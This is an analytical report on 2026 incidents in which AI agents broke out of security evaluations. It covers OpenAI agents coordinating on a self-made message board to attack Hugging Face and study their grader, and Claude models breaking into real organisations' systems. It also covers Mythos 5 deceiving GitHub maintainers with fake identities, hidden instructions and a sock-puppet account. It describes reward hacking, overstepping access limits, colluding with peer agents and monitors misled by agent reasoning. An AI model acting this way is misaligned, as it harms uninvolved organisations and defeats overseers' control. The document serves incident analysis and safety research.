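OpenAI gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can buy, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. This would be expected, since more attempts give an agent more chances to join. But the data don't cleanly separate the effect of time from the effect of the task, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one that is stuck keeps running and has longer to come across the board.

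Communication between agents made matters worse than that arithmetic suggests, because the arithmetic treats each agent's chances as separate. An exploit that one agent in thousands could find was available to hundreds of others within hours.

It also weakened the caps on individual runs. The agent that started the board later met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. It sent its notes to the newcomer, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances, so that agents with more time could use the results. One told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Even if a harness designer caps each run separately, the agents' joint project can therefore have no cap. The sudden drop in activity on July 12 suggests that a common stop would have worked much better.

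### What training had rewarded

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the prototype's training history and found that some tasks had rewarded agents for bypassing their restrictions. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored the system, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and training rewarded the result. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and was rewarded.

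In one training run that contributed to the prototype, this sort of probing became more common as training went on, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training with a collaboration tool, in which working together led to better results.

This is the strongest evidence against OpenAI as model developer, because it suggests that the company's own training strengthened the behavior. But OpenAI is the only source for it, and a rising rate in one training run doesn't prove that the training caused the attack. OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes it as something that "may have contributed".

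But OpenAI can't blame everything on one unusual prototype. Fortune (2026) reports that METR could not confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often. The 95% and 5% shares also don't show that Sol was the safer of the two, since OpenAI hasn't published how many agents ran on each.

### The production harness

OpenAI then built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. It compared the light, generic system prompts it uses to evaluate research models with the harness and system prompt its customers get. With the customer version, the attack rate could fall more than 100-fold.

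OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no underlying rates. It names the ChatGPT harness in one part of the technical report and the Codex harness in another. It also changed the harness and the system prompt together, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. The Codex system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. If that text caused most of the difference, then wording matters a great deal, but the harness designer writes that text once for all tasks. Whoever wrote an individual task would have had little effect on the result.

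Even a 100-fold reduction might not be enough for a test of this size. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems under the light prompt, ten would still do so under the better harness. It took only one agent to find the Hugging Face logins for all the others.

OpenAI also tested other safeguards on records of the incident. One, "auto-review", has a second model check risky tool calls before the harness carries them out, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The monitors that OpenAI now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors' results are probably slightly inflated, because OpenAI had improved them with this kind of behavior in mind. Still, the tests suggest that OpenAI already had most of the tools it needed and had not applied them to its own research.

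The harness also had a more basic fault. OpenAI wanted the agents isolated from each other but gave them a shared service where each could see traces of the others. The agents could write to each other using only their permissions for installing software. OpenAI stresses that they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which is a fair defense, but only for the internet access.

### Why agents crossed a limit they knew about

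OpenAI has not published the prompt. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that ExploitGym comes with standard templates, which a company can use unchanged or edit, and that OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. The best available description is from Wijk and colleagues, who write that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach.

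This instruction was much narrower than "keep trying until the report downloads", and the agents understood it. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote in its reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Part of the explanation is that agents were instructed that they would fail if they used another route, but many had no permitted route that worked. An agent that had already calculated its flag could admit this and expect to fail, or try to hide it. The rule against other routes thus helped cause the attack, because agents went to Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader would enforce it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the grader, and judged this to be the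 main motive for about 60.

The agents also influenced one another. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but considered it authorised after a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In effect, the agents were prompting one another, with no human checking what they wrote. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that training agents to collaborate might explain why they accepted such orders.

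Agents that had doubts also had no obvious person to tell. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried. One noted that there was no user to notify.

The limit had some effect. A few agents left the board after describing the attack as unethical. One asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Another kept using stolen logins but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. These cases were rare, and most agents that expressed a concern went ahead.

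All this weakens the view that a clearer prompt would have prevented the attack. Stating the limit more exactly would have repeated information the agents already had. Telling them that "this task is impossible" was a good answer might have done more, but OpenAI has not reported trying this on these tasks. Results from ImpossibleBench suggest that it would have had a limited effect unless the harness also let the agents stop.

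### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the first message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | After an alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the board, but advised that they did not need to stop the run |
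| July 5–7 | Had crashed the package manager | Responders found the break-in and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed the tests |
| July 10–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Staff did not know |
| July 16–17 | Had lost access to Hugging Face | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | After an alert, staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

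The June 27 alert is the most damaging item. The responders learned that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a service that was supposed to provide only software, and were using it to reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. After that, OpenAI could no longer say that nobody there had seen such behavior, although it says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or grasp what the communication meant. A later section covers the legal tests for whether ignoring a warning like this is negligent.

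OpenAI responded more seriously on July 5, taking the package manager offline, removing the shared login and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. But it treated the episode mainly as a security problem. When the tests resumed, OpenAI again gave agents unsolvable tasks and very large budgets. Many also ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. The agents had a new board within about a day, so erasing the old messages had not removed their tendency to write such messages.

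OpenAI caught the agents because they attacked its own systems, which set off an alert on July 19. That activity had played no part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, since it had found the address of OpenAI's package manager in its own investigation. OpenAI writes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its public summary that they "should have".

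### A rare confluence of events?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal.

In the account by Wijk and colleagues, the combination of these factors looks less like a coincidence, because each step makes the next more likely. An impossible task leads an agent to search widely for ways to cheat. Because the task involves flaws in existing software, the agent thinks of downloading other versions, which takes it to the package manager. There it finds the other agents, most of them also stuck. OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

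Wijk and colleagues also differ from OpenAI over the purpose of the attack. OpenAI's technical report presents it mainly as a search for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues stress that the agents could already produce the flags and were trying to make their cheating look legitimate. This is more worrying than looking up answers, because an agent that studies the grader to fool it is attacking the means of catching it as well as breaking a rule. The public summary is closer to their view, and describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag.

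Some outsiders reject the idea that the incident was an outlier. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay published on the blog Astral Codex Ten before the two reports came out, calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. It argues that companies train models first to predict text and then to succeed at tasks such as coding and hacking, and that this second stage gives a model something like a desire to succeed, along with a preference for whatever helped it succeed before.

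OpenAI's own evidence mostly supports the critics. The company had deliberately trained for persistence and collaboration, two of its three ingredients. The third was tasks without a proper solution, which OpenAI admits are difficult to rule out at the scale of its training. Although the attack was unusual in scale and depended on several unknown flaws in other companies' software, stuck agents had been turning to the package manager since May.

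The outside investigators could not determine how the behavior arose, because the terms of their inquiry excluded training, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies and everything after July 13. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact any non-public information, although the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that, in making some judgment calls, they considered how to keep companies willing to invite outsiders in.

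Their method also had weaknesses. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of words long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the prototype. The sequence of events is fairly reliable, because they checked that the records covered just over 90% of the activity on the board, and it largely matches OpenAI's account. The figures for motives are much less reliable, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications by hand.

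### Rewarding agents for stopping

OpenAI has since tightened its isolation and extended its monitoring. It now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

The remedy most relevant to agent loops is a change in what training rewards. OpenAI is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the cases from May and June, an agent that broke out of its limits could earn a reward, while one that honestly reported being stuck presumably earned little or nothing.

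A grader often can't tell an impossible task from a very difficult one, because nobody has a working solution to every ExploitGym task. Rewarding every claim that a task is impossible may teach agents to give up early, but rewarding only the claims that the grader can confirm still leaves agents little reason to stop when the case is doubtful. Developers can avoid this problem in training by using tasks made impossible on purpose, like those in ImpossibleBench, but agents then have to apply what they learned to tasks that are broken by accident.

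The sharp drop in rule-breaking on SWE-bench Pro from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra, is encouraging. OpenAI says it was already building many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models, but nobody has shown that the reward for stopping caused the drop. That reward would also change only the model, so a harness could still override an honest stop.

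## Anthropic's evaluation incidents and its changed explanation

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and on July 23 Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during what was supposed to be a closed exercise. It found a fourth in August. All four were much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, but they are more informative about causes because Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts, changing one detail at a time. Anthropic abandoned much of its first explanation after seeing the results.

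### The shared set-up

Another company, Irregular, built the exercises, in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a flag, much as in ExploitGym. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the open internet. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking requests from the public. Each agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

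| Model | Why it left the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its target and couldn't abort | Gained administrator rights on an outside organisation's machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | The company's server stopped responding |
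| Internal research model | The exercise shut down its target after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to publish a malicious program on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 outside systems installed the program, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another program |

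In three of the four incidents, the model was stuck when it left the exercise. Anthropic's fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026), shows that Opus 4.7 had already taken about 1,800 steps against the right target. The research model lost its target because the target machine was set to run for only 24 hours, while the harness let the agent continue. In the fourth incident, Mythos 5 chose its plan in about the first 70 steps of a run of nearly 1,900, after reading a document in the exercise that pointed towards PyPI. Anthropic isn't sure whether this was the intended solution but finds it plausible.

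The first three incidents account for six runs out of 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic ran so many tests that even this low rate produced several break-ins, and it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations that it reached in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents.

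### The agent that tried to give up

The January 2026 incident is the clearest documented case of a harness keeping a model running after it tried to stop for a legitimate reason. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month. During the exercise, the model gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's. This made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and used a command that should have ended the run, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its evaluation harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the rest of the run.

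According to Anthropic, the model first looked for permitted ways to get back to its target. When those failed, it explored its surroundings and found an unintended route to the internet, which the research model later used too. It reached an outside organisation's machine, found a password there and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read personal information about one person. The token limit was the only stopping condition that worked.

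If the command had worked, the run would have ended before the model touched anyone else's system. The fault in the harness was therefore a but-for cause of the break-in, and an unusually clear one, because the model had actually tried to exit.

However, the fault didn't force the model to break into anything. It could have kept reporting that the target was gone until its budget ran out, which would have wasted some computing and harmed nobody. Its reasoning also showed little sign of care. Anthropic found that the model treated the attack as part of the exercise in 87% of the reasoning passages, raised the possibility in only 1% that the machines belonged to someone unrelated, and questioned whether it had permission in none.

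Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop. That is fair to the model, but it makes the case worse for the people who ran the harness, because the agent signalled eight times that something was wrong and nobody acted on it. Anthropic found the run about seven months later.

The case is also the least studied. Anthropic discovered it late and has made only a preliminary assessment, without rerunning the transcript. So nobody has tested whether a clear statement of scope would have kept the model out of other people's machines after the abort failed.

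The closest evidence comes from the research model, whose instructions Anthropic rewrote to say that if the environment had failed, it could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. When restarted from around the point where it found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of cases. Like the abort option in ImpossibleBench, the option to stop had a large effect, but it seems to work best before the agent has committed to another route.

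### From harness failure to alignment failure

On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that it had told the models to attack something and told them that they couldn't reach the internet. When the models came across real systems, they "arguably reasonably" took these for part of the exercise, since such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

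Anthropic did not completely clear the models in the post. It noted that Opus 4.7 had continued after realising that its target was real, and that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that would have made a human participant suspicious, such as trying to get money for a phone number so that it could register an email address. Anthropic promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

By August 31, Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its explanation, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It still described a failure of operational security, and still thought that the false statement about internet access had contributed. The first alignment problem was biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The second was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic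 named both problems more firmly in September. It uses "recklessness" to describe a disposition of the model, not in the legal sense.

Anthropic had changed its mind about how much the misconfiguration explained, although the facts about it were the same. In July it had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September it conceded that the models' statements had been too weak a basis for confident claims about their beliefs.

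### Changing one detail and rerunning

Much of the new evidence came from a method called resampling. Researchers cut off a transcript shortly before a harmful step, edit something the model can see, and let the model continue from there. They do this many times and compare the results with continuations of the unedited transcript. If the harmful step becomes much rarer, the detail they edited probably helped cause it.

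This resembles the but-for test in law, which asks whether the harm would have happened without some factor. A court can usually only imagine the answer because nobody can replay the accident, but researchers can rerun an agent repeatedly without that factor and estimate how often the harm still occurs.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What it measured | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
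| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Went ahead outside the exercise | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of scope just before the next step | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped | 0% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | Acted on the real website | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | Acted on the real website | 69% | 23% |
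| Opus 4.7 | Added a note to the model prohibiting access | Acted on the real website | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Backed off within ten turns | 5.5% | 0% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. Anthropic added signs that the situation was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its PyPI plan. In 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, the model then said that the target might be real. Yet it went ahead about as often as before, writing in one case that it was "proceeding regardless". If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer.

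Mythos 5 changed its behavior when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. The model never uploaded the program by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Mythos 5 could also recognise evidence that the systems were real when it wasn't working on the task. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. Its answers to questions also shifted away from that conclusion. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead despite that chance.

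The scope reminder was a statement that only the systems named in the task were permitted targets. Its effect fell by more than half after the model had worked for three turns, which is a problem for anyone relying on a sentence at the top of a prompt. A harness can repeat a limit at every turn, so its designer has a remedy that the prompt's author usually doesn't. The office worker's harness repeated the instruction to carry on, rather than a limit, at every restart.

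Opus 4.7 failed differently. It noted in its reasoning that its target was a real website with real users, but assumed that the company was taking part because the names matched and the exercise network could reach the site. Its behavior therefore changed greatly when it saw signs that the company hadn't agreed to the attack, but not when it saw more proof that the company was real. Even with the banner, the model still read pages and user data, though it mostly went no further.

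According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model acknowledged every time that its actions weren't permitted. A harness that put those two questions to an agent before it entered a new system might have prevented this incident, though nobody has tested that.

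The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had welcomed in July, was mostly luck. The model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns from the same moment. In the other reruns, it might still have stopped later, depending on whether each turn gave it a fresh chance to stop or the same bias toward continuing carried over. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

### Changing the model

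Anthropic also gave the unaltered transcripts to other models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of samples. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, held back in about 85%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always did. Given the same prompt, environment and previous steps, most other models would have been less likely to take that step.

No model did best throughout, however. At the point where the research model turned on its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Each test covered a single turn in which a model continued another model's work, so the results are a rough guide to how each would behave over a whole run.

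The edits point to different responsible parties in different incidents. With Opus 4.7, an explicit limit made the difference, and supplying one was up to whoever wrote the prompt or built the harness. With the research model, an exit made the difference. With Mythos 5, much more of the problem lay in the model, which kept going despite evidence it could interpret correctly in other circumstances.

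But a strong result for one factor doesn't rule out the others. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, whichever model was running. Resampling can show which changes would have helped, but deciding who should have made them requires a separate argument about duties.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* puts more weight on the internet connection. Because one partner built all four exercises, the article treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why some attacked what they found there while others, given the same transcript, mostly held back. The partner also wasn't responsible for everything around the model, since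 Anthropic wrote the prompt and misconfigured the abort command.

The method has weaknesses. A rerun starts in the middle of a transcript, so the model still sees its earlier misconduct and may simply continue it. In longer reruns, another Claude model invents the result of each tool call, and AI graders classify most outcomes. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although its September findings were less flattering than the explanation it had already published.

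Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, gives METR's view of a related document, but it relies only on Anthropic's own risk report and does not investigate the incidents.

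### Repeating the incidents in simulation

A handful of transcripts can't show how common a behavior is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that recreated the incidents' main features. In one set, the model could solve the task only by going outside the stated scope. An AI auditor simulated the outside world, and graders counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious program, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

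Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5 but not better than the earlier Opus 4.7 (22%) and Opus 4.6 (21%), so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier.

Anthropic warns against reading these rates as forecasts. The auditor was trying to draw out bad behavior, which probably pushed the rates up, and nobody knows how often real users set tasks that are impossible in this way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so some of the 30% may come from unconvincing simulations. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a British government test that deliberately gave it access to the real internet.

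Anthropic wrote in July that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The Mythos 5 results also cast doubt on that claim, because the simulated exercises did state their scope and the model still went beyond it in most runs. A stated limit may be more effective when the task can be solved within it.

Anthropic also tested ordinary coding and data work, using tasks that no agent could finish without probing or breaking out of its isolation. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models here too, although the older Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 70% in Anthropic's own figures. The behavior therefore isn't limited to exercises in which someone has told the model to hack.

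A third simulation copied parts of the Hugging Face attack in simplified form. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating did so in 38% of runs. OpenAI had found that its prototype had been rewarded for breaking rules during training, but could only suggest a link with the attack. Anthropic's experiment makes the link more plausible because the attacks followed after researchers changed the training, though only in a simulation with easy exploits.

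### The training that Anthropic left out

Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in a few percent of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them consistently. During the search, Anthropic also found a decision it now regrets.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included a few sets of tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Training for the second version left out these tasks, which Anthropic had weak evidence made the model lazy, and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests,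 though within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now says leaving out the tasks was a mistake, and no longer thinks they caused the laziness. In a later experiment, it finished training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulations, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. This is better evidence for rewarding agents that stop than OpenAI has offered, because both versions started from the same half-trained model. But the score measures how a model reasons, and nobody has shown that the extra training would have prevented the break-ins.

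This is the strongest point against Anthropic as model developer, and it doesn't depend on the misconfigured network. The company had an early, unproven remedy for roughly the right problem and left it out, partly because people preferred working with the version without it. Harness designers face the same conflict when they decide how easily an agent can stop before finishing a task. Here Anthropic made the choice in advance for every user of the model, and the harm fell on organisations that had never used it.

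### New rules for testers

In August, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual filters to follow a set of rules. Testers should confirm that a task can be solved, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish. Before each evaluation, they should check that the test environment is isolated. They should also state what is in scope and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the agent goes outside that scope.

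Under one rule, testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording is an instruction, so it still applies if someone misconfigures the network. The second only describes the setup, and once that description was false, it gave the models a reason to treat the real internet as fake. A prompt author who wants to set a limit should therefore say what the agent may not do, even if the harness is supposed to make it impossible.

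Monitors also need to be designed carefully. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The evaluator in Claude Code's `/goal` command has a similar weakness.

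Newer monitors that Anthropic built to block break-outs as they happen reliably caught these behaviors. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before the harness carries them out, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, because that run looked too much like a normal exercise.

### Ordinary tasks on live websites

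On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases, this time from ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic rates these cases as much less serious than the four break-ins, with minimal effects.

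In most of the incidents, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to a Korean summary of the report on the developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But Anthropic adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so training and monitoring have to cover what the prompt leaves out.

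In the case that drew the most attention, nothing was blocking the agent, so it doesn't fit the pattern. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was doing an automated exercise that required it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one of the pages belonged to a police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, suggesting that it might have information about one of the murders.

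Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

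Haiku 4.5's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had considered harm to the websites and to people whose data might be involved, but apparently not that the model might lie to a murder inquiry. The model also chose the task itself, so no person wrote or read the goal it was pursuing. For the purpose of assigning blame, Anthropic is still the prompt author, because it decided to let a model set its own tasks on real websites without a human checking them first.

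## The UK AI Security Institute's test and the comparison between models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking test in which some agents tried to attack real people and organisations. AISI, a government body, wrote the prompt and ran the harness, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied only the models, whereas both companies had been testing their own models when their incidents occurred. AISI gave the test to seven models, which allows a rough comparison.

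### Open internet, no filters

AISI tries to find out what a model could do in the hands of a skilled attacker. The agents in this test had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' safety filters. It kept the agents separate from its other systems, and none of them tried to break out. They didn't need to, because AISI had given them the internet access they later misused.

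In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt wrongly told the models that they couldn't reach the internet. AISI's standing instructions didn't say this, so Mythos 5 had less reason to treat the internet as part of a simulation.

The blogger Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not limited network access, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had also disabled the filters. AISI partly concedes this, admitting that it was too slow to revisit its judgment of the risk, which it had considered acceptable for earlier models, as models became more capable.

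AISI also points out that the public can't buy these models in the configurations it tested. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the filters in its public model, Fable 5. So at least some customers also use Mythos 5 without those filters.

### The attack on a software project

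Most of the misconduct came from a single run by Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of it. The task instructions mistakenly ruled out the route AISI intended the agent to use. The agent tried other approaches within the rules and failed. It then noticed that a machine on the test network was contacting GitHub, and decided to plant malicious code in a project there so that the machine might download it. The agent had found the project by searching GitHub for words related to the exercise, and the project's developers had nothing to do with the test.

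The agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a code change that contained a malicious program. It used invented identities to email the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read its messages. An outside developer ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware.

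The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and created a second account to vouch for the change. A summary of its reasoning, reproduced by Willison, shows that it planned to delay the second account's message so that it "reads as independent feedback". A maintainer refused the change. According to Bot Mutiny, the agent was still pressuring the maintainers when its token budget ran out and the run ended.

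AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. It learned of the attack on July 28, three days after the misconduct began, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. A monitor designed to watch the test itself could have flagged or blocked the behavior much sooner.

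### The causes AISI identified

AISI first describes how the agent, given a difficult goal, kept looking for ways to achieve it and found some that involved deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI had given the agents open internet access and did not monitor the test as it ran. It also had not told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people.

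AISI controlled most of these factors because it wrote the prompt and designed the harness. Persistence looks more like the model's contribution, but AISI had encouraged that too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of the incident, publishes the agent's standing instructions, which include the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The instructions describe how to submit a flag but not how to report that the task can't be done. AISI is right that nobody asked for deception, but it did ask for persistence without giving the agent a clear way to stop.

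The harness also helped preserve a mistaken belief. Whenever a long run filled the model's context window, the harness had the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. In the main run, the summary described the maintainers as "personas" and parts of the real internet as simulated. The model therefore read its own guess as an established fact when it resumed work.

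AISI reports that in some runs, agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The faulty prompt can't have been a but-for cause in those runs, though it may well have been one in the attack on the GitHub project. AISI's post doesn't separate the runs with the mistake from those without it, so we can't tell how much the mistake raised the rate of misconduct.

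### What the run counts suggest about the models

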